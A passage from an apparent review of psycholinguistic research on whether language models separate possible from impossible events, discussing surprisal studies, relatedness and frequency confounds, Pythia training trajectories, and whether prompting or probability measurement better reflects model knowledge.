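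A more serious limit is the kind of impossibility tested. Kauf and colleagues suggest that future work test events such as a woman giving birth to her mother, a man being killed twice, or a coin landing heads twelve times in ten tosses. The participants in these events are of the right type for the verb, but the events are impossible because of family relations, death or arithmetic. We can't infer how a model would handle them from a high score on sentences about laptops buying teachers.

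### When an object cannot do the job

Glenberg and Robertson's scenarios for human participants avoid animacy violations. In one, Erik has waded barefoot in a lake and uses his shirt, his glasses or his towel to dry his feet. A person uses an object in all three versions, so none violates a selectional restriction, but glasses would not dry anyone's feet. Shirts and glasses are about equally unrelated to the scenario, as measured by LSA, while towels are more closely related.

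Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, gave all eighteen scenarios to BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3. For BERT and RoBERTa, they hid the object and measured its surprisal given the rest of the text. They also repeated Glenberg and Robertson's similarity measurements, using BERT's internal representations instead of LSA.

GPT-3 processes text from left to right, so its surprisal at the object can't reflect the words "to dry his feet", which come later. Jones and colleagues therefore measured surprisal both for the object alone and averaged over the object and the words that follow. All their comparisons controlled for how common each object's name is.

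None of the measures from BERT or RoBERTa reliably separated shirts from glasses. RoBERTa's surprisal and one of the BERT similarity measures separated towels from shirts, so these models picked out the usual object for the job but did not distinguish an unusual object that works from one that doesn't. GPT-3's surprisal, by contrast, was higher for glasses than for shirts on both measures (p = 0.003 and p = 0.010), with no detectable difference between shirts and towels.

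Jones and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may be using deeper cues than which words occur together. But they tested only eighteen scenarios, so finding no difference between shirts and towels is weak evidence for this. They point out that a larger sample might also have revealed an effect in BERT. GPT-3's advantage could come from its size (175 billion parameters, compared with BERT's 340 million) or from its much larger body of training text, and the experiment cannot show which.

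The GPT-3 result is based on averages across the eighteen scenarios, and a small difference in nearly every scenario could produce the same average as a large difference in a few. Jones and colleagues do not report how many scenarios GPT-3 ranked correctly, so its result cannot be compared directly with the 97% that MPT achieved in the role-swap test.

GPT-3's surprisal falls far short of explaining people's judgments. In a new experiment, 123 students rated how sensible the scenarios were from 1 to 7, and each student saw only one version of each. GPT-3's surprisal for the object explained 13% of the variation in their ratings of the versions with shirts and glasses. Whether the object could do the job explained 34%, and it still improved the predictions after Jones and colleagues accounted for any of the model measures.

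*Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence*, a workshop report also from 2022, gives a harsher account, saying Glenberg and Jones found that all three models struggled. The two accounts are compatible if "struggled" means fell well short of people, but GPT-3 did make the distinction on average, something LSA could not do.

Glenberg attributes people's success to bodily experience, which a language model lacks. Jones and colleagues treat this as one possibility among several, including innate concepts and a capacity for deliberate reasoning. They also cite Johns and Jones (2012), who added people's descriptions of how things look and feel to a model based on word statistics. That model ranked towels first, shirts second and glasses last, as people do. LSA may therefore have lacked perceptual information, but a model can evidently get this information without a body.

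Newer models may also have seen the same scenarios before, which is a problem for retesting. The Decoder's *Why ChatGPT and other language AIs don't know what they're saying* mentions learning from earlier inputs as a possible reason for GPT-4's better performance, and recommends inventing new examples. In one new example, GPT-4 answered that a cup with its bottom cut off would hold water better than a light bulb with its bottom cut off. The bulb would work better because it forms a bowl when turned over. One wrong answer from a model released in 2023 is weak evidence, but using new items is the right way to rule out memory of old ones.

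### From improbable to inconceivable

Hu and colleagues directly compared impossible events with improbable ones. Unlike Kauf and colleagues' role swaps, their phrases cover all four modal categories. The table shows how often people chose the intended label for each category and how likely another group thought the events were.

| Category | Example: chilling a drink using | Intended label chosen | Average likelihood (0 to 100) |
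|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | ice | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | snow | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | fire | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | yesterday | 83% | 4.2 |

People agreed most about the two extremes. They chose "improbable" for the improbable events only slightly more than half the time. This may be because many of these events did not seem especially unlikely, as their average likelihood rating was 45.6, close to the middle of the scale. By contrast, events like the guard writing a prescription scored near the bottom of Vega-Mendoza and colleagues' plausibility scale, so Hu and colleagues' improbable events are much easier to tell from impossible ones than the odd but possible events in that experiment.

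On average, the models rated impossible events as less likely than improbable ones. Their average surprisal was lowest for probable events and rose for improbable, impossible and inconceivable events, in that order. The models' probabilities also predicted people's likelihood ratings across the four categories, and they separated impossible from inconceivable events, which people's ratings did not.

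This doesn't mean that the models draw the distinction better than people. A scale from 0 to 100 has a lower limit, while surprisal has no upper limit. Two phrases with probabilities of one in ten thousand and one in ten million both round to 0%, but their surprisals are 9.2 and 16.1. People who think that two events will never happen can't show on such a scale that one of them is also meaningless, though they can by choosing a label.

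A simpler program failed to reproduce the models' pattern. It estimated a phrase's probability from how often its *n-grams*, or short runs of consecutive words, occur in text. Few people have written about chilling a drink "using fire", and even fewer "using yesterday", so counts of exact phrases can offer little guidance about either. The models must have generalised from other text. Hu and colleagues also used saved copies of OLMo, an open model, to trace how the separation develops during training.

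They conclude that a learner could acquire fine distinctions among extremely rare events from the statistics of language. They do not settle whether people regard the inconceivable as an extreme form of the impossible or as something different in kind. Surprisal cannot answer that question, because it is continuous and has no threshold where impossibility begins. An improbable ending in one context could have the same surprisal as an impossible ending in another.

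The failure of the n-gram program also doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. "Yesterday" has little to do with drinks or cooling them, so a model could give it a low probability because it doesn't fit the topic. A language model would pick up that kind of association, which counts of consecutive words would miss.

### Tests in which the cues never conflict

In all these experiments, a model could do well without separating possibility from the other things that make a sentence probable. A teacher buying a laptop is typical as well as possible, so a model that tracked only how ordinary events are would rank every such pair correctly. Relatedness favours neither version, because both contain the same words. In the scenarios about drying one's feet, Glenberg and Robertson balanced relatedness between the objects that work and those that don't, so the scenarios didn't test whether GPT-3 would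 reject a closely related object that would fail. Snow is a more ordinary way to chill a drink than fire is, and it is also more closely associated with cold.

In the parking-ticket sentences, by contrast, the explorer is hardly more typical than the brake, and the brake is more strongly associated with the other words. Michaelov and colleagues used sentences like these to vary possibility, typicality and relatedness separately, and they argue that the earlier successes do not hold up under this test.

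## What happens when the impossible word fits the topic better?

A related word earlier in the text can raise a word's probability in a language model. People show a similar effect, called *priming*, when they respond faster to "pilot" after reading "airplane". Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, tested two sizes of BERT for priming by placing a single word before a sentence with a gap. BERT generally gave a word such as "pilot" a higher probability in "I want to become a ____" when "airplane" came first than when "table" did.

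The effect was largest when the sentence said little about the missing word. When the sentence strongly suggested one word, putting a related word in front often made that word less likely. In a sentence about someone cooking eggs, ____ and toast, the larger BERT gave "bacon" a probability of 0.78 after "meteorite", but after "pork", "bacon" was not among its top five guesses. The missing words in this experiment all made sense in their sentences, so it could not show whether association leads models to prefer words that don't make sense.

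Michaelov and Bergen (2022), in *Collateral facilitation in humans and language models*, tested this with sentences from three N400 experiments. In the first set, for example, Meg goes to the park to walk her "dog", "tail" or "tyre". In the second, a commuter drives to work in her "car", "brakes" or "poetry". The third contains Metusalem and colleagues' scenarios, including the museum visitor who waits in a long "painting" or "toothbrush". They gave all three sets to eight models and compared the surprisal of the two senseless words in each sentence. The related word, such as "tail", was significantly less surprising in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and sentence set. The exception was BERT, the weakest of the eight models, on the second set.

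Michaelov and Bergen, who were mainly interested in people, argue that the smaller N400 to related nonsense does not require a separate associative mechanism in the brain, because a system that only predicts words can evidently produce the same effect. The result is only suggestive about whether models separate the possible from the impossible. Neither "brakes" nor "poetry" makes sense, so assigning "brakes" a higher probability is not a mistake about what could happen.

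Association also affects the text that models write. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024) calls it *semantic leakage* when a word in the prompt influences the output for no good reason. For example, GPT-4o continued "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" with "eucalyptus leaves".

### Setting relatedness against possibility

Michaelov and colleagues compared impossible words with possible ones in a test they call the Sherlock Holmes task, after the detective's rule that once you have eliminated the impossible, whatever remains, however improbable, must be true. Their English sentences come from Vega-Mendoza and colleagues and have five endings each. For example, "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" can end in "doctor", "patient", "guest", "medication" or "stamp". The last two are animacy violations, and of these only "medication" fits the topic.

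Pairing each possible ending with each impossible one gives six comparisons. A model gets a pair right if it gives the possible sentence the higher probability. The table shows the share of pairs that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion parameters) got right. It also shows the lowest and highest scores among all the models. The words in the table are examples of each type of ending.

| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Llama 3.1 8B | All models |
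|---|---|---|---|
| doctor (typical, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 1.000 | 0.955 to 1.000 |
| doctor (typical, related) | medication (related) | 0.981 | 0.858 to 0.981 |
| patient (atypical, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 0.974 | 0.871 to 0.987 |
| patient (atypical, related) | medication (related) | 0.794 | 0.690 to 0.794 |
| guest (atypical, unrelated) | stamp (unrelated) | 0.794 | 0.684 to 0.845 |
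| guest (atypical, unrelated) | medication (related) | 0.310 | 0.168 to 0.426 |

All of them are base models, from ten families, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters. The paper reports 35 models, but its table of English scores lists 40. It also reports 154 pairs for each English comparison, but the scores are fractions of 155, the number of items in Vega-Mendoza and colleagues' set. The counts below use 155.

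The first two rows agree with the earlier studies. When the possible event is also typical, models almost always prefer it, and a related impossible word causes few errors. Michaelov and colleagues also replicated Kauf and colleagues' finding that models rank typical events above atypical ones less reliably than above impossible ones.

The lower rows are new. Llama gave possible endings like "patient" a higher probability than impossible ones like "stamp" in 151 of 155 pairs. Replacing the possible endings with unrelated words like "guest" reduced this to 123, as did replacing the impossible endings with related words like "medication". With both replacements, the possible ending had the higher probability in only 48 pairs.

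### Do the two effects add up?

The fall to 48% looks sudden partly because percentages obscure how the two effects combine. Each replacement alone lowers the score by 18 percentage points, and subtracting 18 points twice from 97.4% gives about 61%, well above the actual score. But a score near 100% leaves little room to show a model's advantage, so equal changes in percentage do not mean equal changes in preference.

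*Log-odds* avoid this problem. They are the logarithm of the number of pairs right divided by the number wrong, so zero means chance and the scale has no upper or lower limit. The following calculation does not appear in the paper but uses only its published scores:

- For "patient" against "stamp", Llama had 151 right and 4 wrong, which gives log-odds of 3.63.
- After either replacement, it had 123 right and 32 wrong, which gives 1.35, a drop of 2.28.
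- If the two drops simply add up, both replacements together should give 3.63 − 2.28 − 2.28 = −0.93, or 28% right.
- The actual result was 48 right and 107 wrong, which gives −0.80, or 31% right.

The two effects are thus nearly additive. Two moderate biases that each leave the model right most of the time are together enough to reverse its preference in the hardest comparison. The same calculation predicts 17% for Gemma 2 9B, which scored 17%, and 39% for BLOOM 1.7B, which scored 43%. It is less accurate for Mistral NeMo, which scored 31% against a prediction of 41%.

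These predictions are rough, since they depend heavily on a few errors in the easiest comparison. If Llama had got two more of those pairs wrong, its predicted score would have been 37% instead of 28%.

### How far below chance are the scores?

If a model guessed on all 155 pairs, its expected score would be 0.5, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 155), or 0.040. Llama's score of 0.310 is 4.7 standard errors below that, and guessing would almost never produce a score that low.

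The 40 models averaged 0.32 in this comparison, ranging from 0.168 for Gemma 2 9B to 0.426 for BLOOM 1.7B. Only BLOOM 1.7B scored within two standard errors of chance, so its score could be the result of guessing. The other 39 scored low enough to suggest a real preference for the impossible sentence. Gemma 2 9B also ranked every typical ending above the unrelated impossible one, so a model can get a perfect score on the easy comparison and still make errors on the hard one.

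The Mandarin results, from 25 of the models, show a similar pattern with verbs. The test sentences, from Chow and Phillips, describe a student who "solved", "hung", "baffled" or "restrained" a maths problem.

| Possible verb | Impossible verb | All models |
|---|---|---|
| solved (typical, related) | restrained (unrelated) | 0.776 to 0.983 |
| solved (typical, related) | baffled (related) | 0.655 to 0.897 |
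| hung (atypical, unrelated) | restrained (unrelated) | 0.466 to 0.690 |
| hung (atypical, unrelated) | baffled (related) | 0.224 to 0.500 |

No model scored above chance on the last comparison. It used only about 58 pairs, so the standard error is larger, at 0.066, but 20 of the 25 models still scored more than two standard errors below chance.

The third row differs from the English results. When neither verb fitted the topic, the models averaged only 0.55, so they hardly distinguished between hanging a maths problem and restraining one. Because they preferred the possible verb so little, even a weak effect of relatedness could push the scores below chance. "Baffled" also makes sense if the sentence's roles are reversed, which gives it an advantage the English nouns lack.

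### What a score below chance means

A model that cannot tell two kinds of sentence apart should score about 50%. Llama scores 31%, so reversing all its answers would give 69%. It therefore responds to some difference between the sentences, but one that favours the wrong sentence in most pairs. Typicality cannot be the cause, since people rate endings like "guest" as slightly more plausible than endings like "medication". The obvious candidate is relatedness, which favours "medication".

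The score records which of two sentences is more probable, but not by how much, so the two sentences in an error can both be very improbable. These errors therefore do not mean that Llama represents medications as discovering cures. When a typical ending such as "doctor" is available, Llama gives it a higher probability than the related impossible ending in 98% of pairs.

Possibility, or something that accompanies it, still influences the model's predictions, although relatedness outweighs it in the hardest comparison. In two other comparisons, the possible and impossible words are both atypical and about equally related to the topic. Llama chose the possible word in 79% of these pairs, whether both words fitted the topic or neither did.

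Michaelov and colleagues suggest that models may rely on typicality and relatedness "rather than actual world knowledge". The 79% figure is some evidence against the strongest version of this claim, because neither typicality nor relatedness explains much of it. But it is not good evidence of world knowledge, because in every English pair the possible word names a person and the impossible word names an object. As with Kauf and colleagues' role swaps, a model could succeed just by learning where nouns for people usually occur.

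People seem to respond differently to the same kinds of sentences. In Vega-Mendoza and colleagues' main experiment, the N400 was smaller on average for possible words that didn't fit the topic than for impossible words that did, the opposite of the models' preference. Michaelov and Bergen had suggested that language models' predictions resemble the N400 more than they resemble people's guesses in a cloze test. That doesn't seem to hold for these sentences, where association seems to influence models more than readers. But this compares a model's ranking of individual pairs with an average over many readers and sentences, and Paczynski and Kuperberg's earlier experiment appears to show N400s of about the same size for the two kinds of word.

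### Size and training

Larger models usually do better on tests of language, so Michaelov and colleagues checked whether this problem disappears with size. They used Pythia, a series of ten models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Its developers released copies saved throughout training, so researchers can follow how each ability develops. The table shows the largest model at four points in training. Each training step covers about two million tokens.

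| Pythia 12B | Untrained | 1,000 steps | 8,000 steps | 143,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor against medication | 0.426 | 0.574 | 0.877 | 0.923 |
| patient against medication | 0.419 | 0.529 | 0.716 | 0.735 |
| guest against stamp | 0.458 | 0.510 | 0.768 | 0.735 |
| guest against medication | 0.458 | 0.368 | 0.252 | 0.290 |

The first three scores rise during training and the last one falls. The other nine models also ended below where they started on the hardest comparison. The average over all ten fell from 0.46 before training to 0.32 at the end. Only the 31-million-parameter model scored above 0.5, reaching 0.503 in its first few steps, when it had learned almost nothing. Untrained models score slightly below 0.5, perhaps because they give every token about the same probability, which puts words with several tokens at a disadvantage.

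It makes sense that training makes matters worse. In ordinary text, a word that fits the topic is usually a better guess than one that doesn't, and all the typical endings in these sentences fit their topics. A model that learns to predict text well will learn to use this cue. Michaelov and colleagues compare this reliance on topic to shortcuts that other researchers have found in AI systems, which work on most examples but fail when the cue is misleading.

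They also warn that the problem may get worse as models train on more data. The evidence for this is mixed. Some scores on the hardest comparison fit the warning. XGLM scored 0.329 with 564 million parameters and 0.245 with 7.5 billion, and both Gemma 1 models scored about 0.4, compared with less than 0.2 for both Gemma 2 models. But the Llama models improved slightly with size, from 0.277 to 0.310, and the Qwen 2.5 models showed no clear trend. Among the Pythia models with at least 160 million parameters, the final scores vary between 0.25 and 0.34 without a steady decline. The 31-million and 70-million-parameter Pythia models had the best final score, 0.381, but they were worse than the large ones at almost everything else, so they were probably just closer to guessing.

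Model size made little difference even when relatedness was balanced. Pythia's final scores for endings like "guest" against endings like "stamp" rose from 0.561 in the smallest model to 0.781 at 1 billion parameters, then stopped rising. BLOOM's smallest model, with 560 million parameters, scored 0.845, higher than any larger model in the study. In these sentences, the preference for possible events levels off at a small model size, while the preference for typical events keeps growing as models get larger. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, so the study cannot show whether the pattern continues in much larger ones.

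### Could something else explain the errors?

Michaelov and colleagues discuss several objections, including that a model might treat an impossible sentence as the start of a sensible one or as figurative. The added full stop reduces the first risk. For the second, they rely on Vega-Mendoza and colleagues' screening of the English sentences.

An impossible sentence seems easier to read figuratively when the impossible word is related to the topic. For example, one sentence says that scientific research "was funded by the microscope", which could loosely mean that income from selling a microscope paid for it. If models often adopted such readings, the errors would look like an effect of relatedness. But people could also read the sentences figuratively, and they still rated related impossible endings as less plausible than unrelated possible ones. The Mandarin sentences have no such ratings.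 Michaelov and colleagues reply that the similar results in the two languages make this explanation unlikely, but that argument is weaker because figurative readings could affect both.

The small number of sentences is a more limited problem, since 155 pairs are enough to show that Llama is below chance, though not to rank two models whose scores differ by a few points. All the models were also tested on the same sentences, so the 40 similar results are not independent. If these sentences were unusual, every model could be wrong for the same reason. The Mandarin results help because they come from another experiment and use different words.

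Lepori and colleagues later tested models on the same English sentences and also found that probabilities were "systematically misled" when the impossible word was the related one, although the models' internal activations separated the possible sentences from the impossible ones. Their analyses mostly use Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 models with at least 2 billion parameters, all of which Michaelov and colleagues had already tested, so the result confirms the earlier measurement more than it extends it.

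The study also tests only animacy violations, as Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge, so it doesn't show whether models do even worse with events that break a law of nature. The four-category scale suggests they might, because it classes a medication that discovers a cure as inconceivable, which should make it easier to reject than those events. But sentences about broken laws of nature may contain different cues, and a model could find them easier or harder for reasons unrelated to the scale.

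### Word frequency

The most serious alternative explanation is that models just prefer common words. Michaelov and colleagues tested this with a statistical model that used the frequency, relatedness and typicality of both words in an English pair to predict whether a language model would get the pair right. Each of these six properties made a difference after accounting for the others. A correct answer was more likely when the possible word was more common, more related or more typical, and less likely when the impossible word was.

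Frequency improved the predictions the most. The test statistics measure how much worse the predictions become without a given property. They were 394 and 303 for the frequency of the possible and impossible words, 176 and 198 for relatedness, and 129 and 127 for typicality. Michaelov and colleagues accept that frequency may be a confound and call for more work on it.

Word frequency probably determines the result for many individual pairs, but it explains the difference between the comparisons poorly. Vega-Mendoza and colleagues matched the atypical endings for average frequency, so "medication" endings are not much more common than "guest" endings overall. The effect of relatedness also remained when the analysis accounted for frequency. There is no such analysis for Mandarin, so differences in verb frequency could still explain part of that result.

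Evidence from ordinary text also suggests that relatedness has an effect of its own. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined how more than 1,400 saved copies of models predicted words in sentences from the web. They found that a word's similarity to its context helped predict the probability a model gave it, even after accounting for how common the word was and how often it followed the four words before it. This held from early in training until the end, in models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The correlation doesn't prove that the models compute similarity, but it makes it unlikely that frequency alone produced the effect in the constructed sentences.

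After the first steps of training, the same three properties together explained at least half of the variation in word probabilities for every model. They explained least in the largest models, whose predictions must therefore depend more on other information. This fits the Pythia results, where larger models did better on most comparisons but were still affected by relatedness.

*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, September 2026) tests the effect of word frequency on newer and larger base models. Its minimal pairs contrast a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, such as "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". White and Arase generated versions with common words and versions with very rare ones, typically words that occur less than once in ten million. Rare words made sentences much less probable, but they reduced the share of pairs that seven base models ranked correctly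 by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. The largest drop was in Gemma 4 31B, from 78.6% to 76.0%.

In these pairs, both sentences contain words of similar frequency, so a preference for common words largely cancels out. The small drop suggests that rare words are mainly a problem when only one sentence has them, which supports matching frequencies, as Vega-Mendoza and colleagues did. The losses were concentrated in contrasts that depend on information about a particular word, including whether it names something animate. So if a model is less reliable at treating a rare noun such as "gravedigger" as a person, the possible sentence could be at a disadvantage even when the impossible word is equally rare. Gemma 4's grammar scores don't show whether it would still prefer the medication to the guest.

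## Is sentence probability a fair test, and do models do better when asked?

One could object that Llama 3.1 8B's preference for the medication over the guest is no mistake, because the model was trained to predict text. A text predictor should give high probability to what people write, even when it describes something that can't happen. For example, "dragon" was the right guess for the wizard's fire-breathing companion.

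A wrong ranking therefore doesn't necessarily show that a model lacks knowledge. However, the dragon is an easy case because stories about dragons are common. No familiar story has a medication discovering a cure, and people almost never write that sentence or the one about the guest, so a model has to estimate both probabilities from other evidence, including how well each word fits the topic. The objection explains why a model would use topic fit, but it doesn't establish whether a perfect predictor of text would also give the medication sentence a higher probability.

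### The same dispute over grammar

Linguists disagree about whether a model's probabilities reveal what it has learned about grammar, and some of their arguments also apply to possibility. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, assume that a sentence's probability depends on the message a writer wants to express and on whether the writer expresses it grammatically:

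P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

Here s is the sentence and m is a message. The value of g is 1 if the writer follows the grammar and 0 if the writer makes an error. The sum runs over all messages and both values of g. P(m) is the probability that someone wants to express message m.

A grammatical sentence can be less probable than an ungrammatical one if its message is unlikely. GPT-2 gives the correct sentence "The moons emerge" a higher surprisal (a lower probability) than the incorrect "The moon emerge", because people seldom mention more than one moon. The two sentences differ in meaning as well as grammar, so this result doesn't show that GPT-2 has failed to learn subject-verb agreement.

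A fair comparison keeps the message the same. If errors are rare and about equally likely for every message, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues show that the two sentences in a well-matched pair have approximately these probabilities:

log P(grammatical sentence) ≈ log P(m)

log P(ungrammatical sentence) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

The small number ε is the probability of an error. The derivation treats A as a constant, although it depends on how many different errors are possible and on how probable the messages of similar sentences are. Subtracting one line from the other removes P(m), so the difference reflects only the error.

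The framework also predicts that no single cut-off will separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones when they have different messages. On English test sentences, GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B ranked about 80% of matched pairs correctly. When Hu, Wilcox and colleagues pooled the sentences instead of pairing them, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence outscored a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after they corrected for length and word frequency. Poor separation therefore does not prove that a model has failed to learn the grammar.

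### How far the argument carries over to possibility

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues do not apply their framework to possibility, but the step is short. "The cure for the disease was discovered by the guest" and the same sentence with "medication" are both grammatical. Each one's probability is therefore roughly that of its message:

log P(guest sentence) − log P(medication sentence) ≈ log P(m₁) − log P(m₂)

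A test of grammar tries to remove the difference in probability between messages, but a test of what is possible measures only that difference. The probability of a message, P(m), depends partly on whether the event could happen, but also on how often such events occur, whether people find them worth mentioning, and how often people joke or tell stories about impossible events.

Matching the sentences more closely cannot remove these influences, because any change that makes a possible event impossible also changes the message. Researchers can only balance the other influences or vary them separately, as Michaelov and colleagues did with typicality and relatedness. Minimal pairs are therefore weaker evidence about possibility than about grammar.

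The framework also suggests why relatedness might raise the probability of an impossible sentence even in a perfect predictor. Writers make mistakes, so part of a sentence's probability comes from writers who meant to write a similar sentence. For grammatical sentences, the derivation leaves out this part because it assumes that no similar message is much more probable. That assumption is doubtful for an impossible sentence that fits its topic. "The student baffled the maths problem" could be a garbled version of "The maths problem baffled the student", and "medication" could be a slip for "medic". It is unclear how large this effect is, or whether it could explain scores as low as Llama's.

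Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, reject probability as a measure of grammar even for matched pairs. By "impossible language" they mean ungrammatical sentences, not impossible events. They argue that high surprisal doesn't prove a sentence is ungrammatical, just as a diner's look of disgust doesn't prove a dish is too salty, because too much oregano could cause the same look.

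Researchers tested eight models on 50 sentences, each with four altered versions. For example, "John was craving a glass of cold water" was changed to end in "cold beer", "water cold", "cold tears" or "cold laptops". If surprisal were a specific sign of bad grammar, it should have risen most for "water cold". But it rose by a similar amount for versions like "cold tears", and consistently more for versions like "cold laptops".

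The framework of Hu, Wilcox and colleagues allows for this result, because "cold laptops" changes the message and "water cold" does not. The two sides still disagree about whether a matched pair can isolate grammar. Tests of possibility always change the message, and both arguments imply that a gap in probability there shows that something separates the two sentences without identifying what it is.

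The results also bear on possibility, since one can drink tears but not laptops. The models gave the impossible versions a higher surprisal than the merely odd ones. Four of the eight models, including OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, had training beyond text prediction. But tears are a liquid, so they also fit "a glass of cold" better than laptops do. Word association would therefore also predict this result, as it would in most of the earlier tests.

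### Early expectation and considered judgment

Sentence probability also differs from the considered human judgment that people usually have in mind when they say a model "should know better". Someone who says that a medication can't discover a cure has read the whole sentence and thought about it, while a base model's probability for "medication" is a prediction based only on the words before it.

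The closest human counterpart to a base model's sentence probabilities is the N400, a brain response that word association also affects. People's considered answers depend much less on association, so testing the model's probabilities against those answers compares a first expectation with a considered judgment.

This explains why association affects models at all, but it doesn't fully account for their errors, because association seems to affect models more than it affects even the early human response.

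Asking the model a question would allow a fairer comparison with people's considered answers, but for several years researchers found that asking gave worse results than measuring probabilities.

### Early comparisons of asking and measuring

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested three Flan-T5 models from Google and three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models from OpenAI. One task used 395 pairs such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". For the direct measure, they compared the probabilities of "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the". They also asked the models to choose between the two, using three wordings of the question, and compared the probabilities of the two answers.

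Across this task and three others on word prediction and grammar, the direct measure nearly always did at least as well as asking questions. The less a question resembled ordinary word prediction, the less its results agreed with the direct measure. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer does not prove that a model lacks the relevant knowledge, because answering also requires understanding the question and responding in the required form.

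They suggest that this resembles the distinction in linguistics between *competence*, what a speaker knows, and *performance*, what the speaker does on a given occasion. A model's probabilities would correspond to its competence and its answers to its performance. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued against applying this distinction to language models. People can recover from a slip if they have more time, Katzir wrote, but more time doesn't help a language model, so its errors must reflect its competence.

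Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, returned to the sentences about teachers, laptops, nannies and boys. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of 7-billion-parameter Mistral, Falcon and MPT models. On the pairs with impossible events, all six versions gave the ordinary sentence the higher probability between 93% and 97% of the time. On the pairs with unlikely events, where two people swap roles, they did so between 71% and 82% of the time.

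Further training therefore didn't close the gap between impossible and unlikely events. It lowered Mistral's score on unlikely events from 82% to 73%. Across the three models, much of the drop came from active sentences such as "The nanny tutored the boy" rather than their passive versions.

The answers to questions varied much more. Falcon and MPT did no better than chance with any of the four prompts. The table shows Mistral's results on the unlikely events.

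| How the researchers obtained the judgment | Base Mistral | Instruction-tuned Mistral | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the probabilities of the two sentences | 82% | 73% | 50% |
| Ask which of the two is more plausible | 63% | 84% | 50% |
| Define plausibility, then ask about one sentence, yes or no | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ask for a rating from 1 to 7 | 46% | 61% | 50% |
| Ask whether one sentence is plausible, yes or no | 14% | 46% | 25% |

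The second row is an exception to the general finding. When the instruction-tuned model had to choose between the two sentences, its answers were better than its own probabilities and slightly better than the base model's probabilities. But it scored 50% on a yes-or-no question about the same sentences. Kauf, Lenci and colleagues therefore consider probabilities the more reliable measure, though they accept that a prompt designed for one model and task might do better.

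Their second experiment found a weakness in whole-sentence scores. "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail" is odd by itself but makes sense if the girl has dressed up as a canary for Halloween. In at least 90% of the items, the models gave "beak" a higher probability after a sentence about the costume than after one that only called a child cute. The whole sentence was more probable after the costume sentence in only 76% to 84% of items. Once "beak" had appeared, the models quickly adapted to it, and the words about the tail were sometimes more probable without the costume than with it. This problem should matter less for the conflicting-cue sentences, which usually have only a full stop after the critical word.

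Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. Their models were small or are long out of date, and most of the tests required only a single word or number as the answer. No model could write out intermediate steps before answering, although Hu and Levy noted that doing so might correct some errors.

### Stated answers have biases of their own

Newer models follow instructions much better, but their answers can still depend on how the question is asked. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models with yes-or-no questions about words such as "probably", "might" and "must". In one question, the model is told that Savir is probably going to be at a party and must say whether it is true that Savir might be there. The benchmark's 14,320 prompts vary in their names, activities and question wording.

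A model that always answered "yes" would be right whenever "yes" was the correct answer. To expose this, Hasan and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for questions where "yes" is correct and questions where "no" is correct, and reported the lower figure. Only nine of the 29 models scored above chance. Most models leaned towards one answer whatever the question, some "yes" and others "no". Rewording a negation, such as using "not correct" instead of "incorrect", changed accuracy by up to 64 percentage points.

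Most of these were open models rather than the leading commercial ones, and the questions were about what follows from a statement, not whether an event could happen. The result is still a reason for caution about asking models questions instead of measuring sentence probabilities. A model that tends to answer "no" will correctly deny that a brake can issue a parking ticket, but it may also wrongly deny that an explorer can. A test with only impossible events could not distinguish this bias from knowledge.

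### Plausible events and the boundary between grades

Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026), in *STRIVE*, asked newer models for more detailed judgments. STRIVE is a system in which one model writes sets of four sentences for psycholinguistic experiments and another checks them. Within a set, only one part of the event changes. In one example, somebody is catching a soccer ball with their hands on a soccer field:

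| Who is catching the ball | Intended grade | People's average rating for sentences of this grade |
|---|---|---|
| a goalie | clearly plausible | 1.21 |
| a referee | somewhat plausible | 1.89 |
| a hockey player | somewhat implausible | 2.58 |
| a ballerina | clearly implausible | 3.86 |

Eight psycholinguistics students rated the plausibility of 120 sentences from 30 sets on a scale from 1 (most plausible) to 4 (least plausible). The average ratings followed the intended order, but the students disagreed most about sentences like the one with the hockey player. These sentences were also the hardest for the models used as evaluators, the best of which reached only 57% accuracy on them.

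This figure partly reflects the labels. An average of 2.58 is almost midway between "somewhat plausible" and "somewhat implausible", so a model's answer could differ from the intended label and still match many people's. Across all four grades of plausibility, GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort agreed with the students about as well as they agreed with one another. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.530 between the model and the students and 0.529 among the students.

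More reasoning effort generally brought the models' ratings closer to the human ratings, but it did not guarantee that a model would pass the main test of whether it could stand in for a human rater. Only two of the six models passed, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Sonnet did so with its reasoning mode switched off.

STRIVE measures typicality rather than possibility, since everyone in the example, including the ballerina, can catch a ball. Models wrote the test sentences, so they cover only the kinds of odd events that models come up with. The test does show that recent models, when asked, can judge plausibility in a way that matches people's judgments, which the older Falcon and MPT models could not.

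### Using plausibility to interpret a sentence

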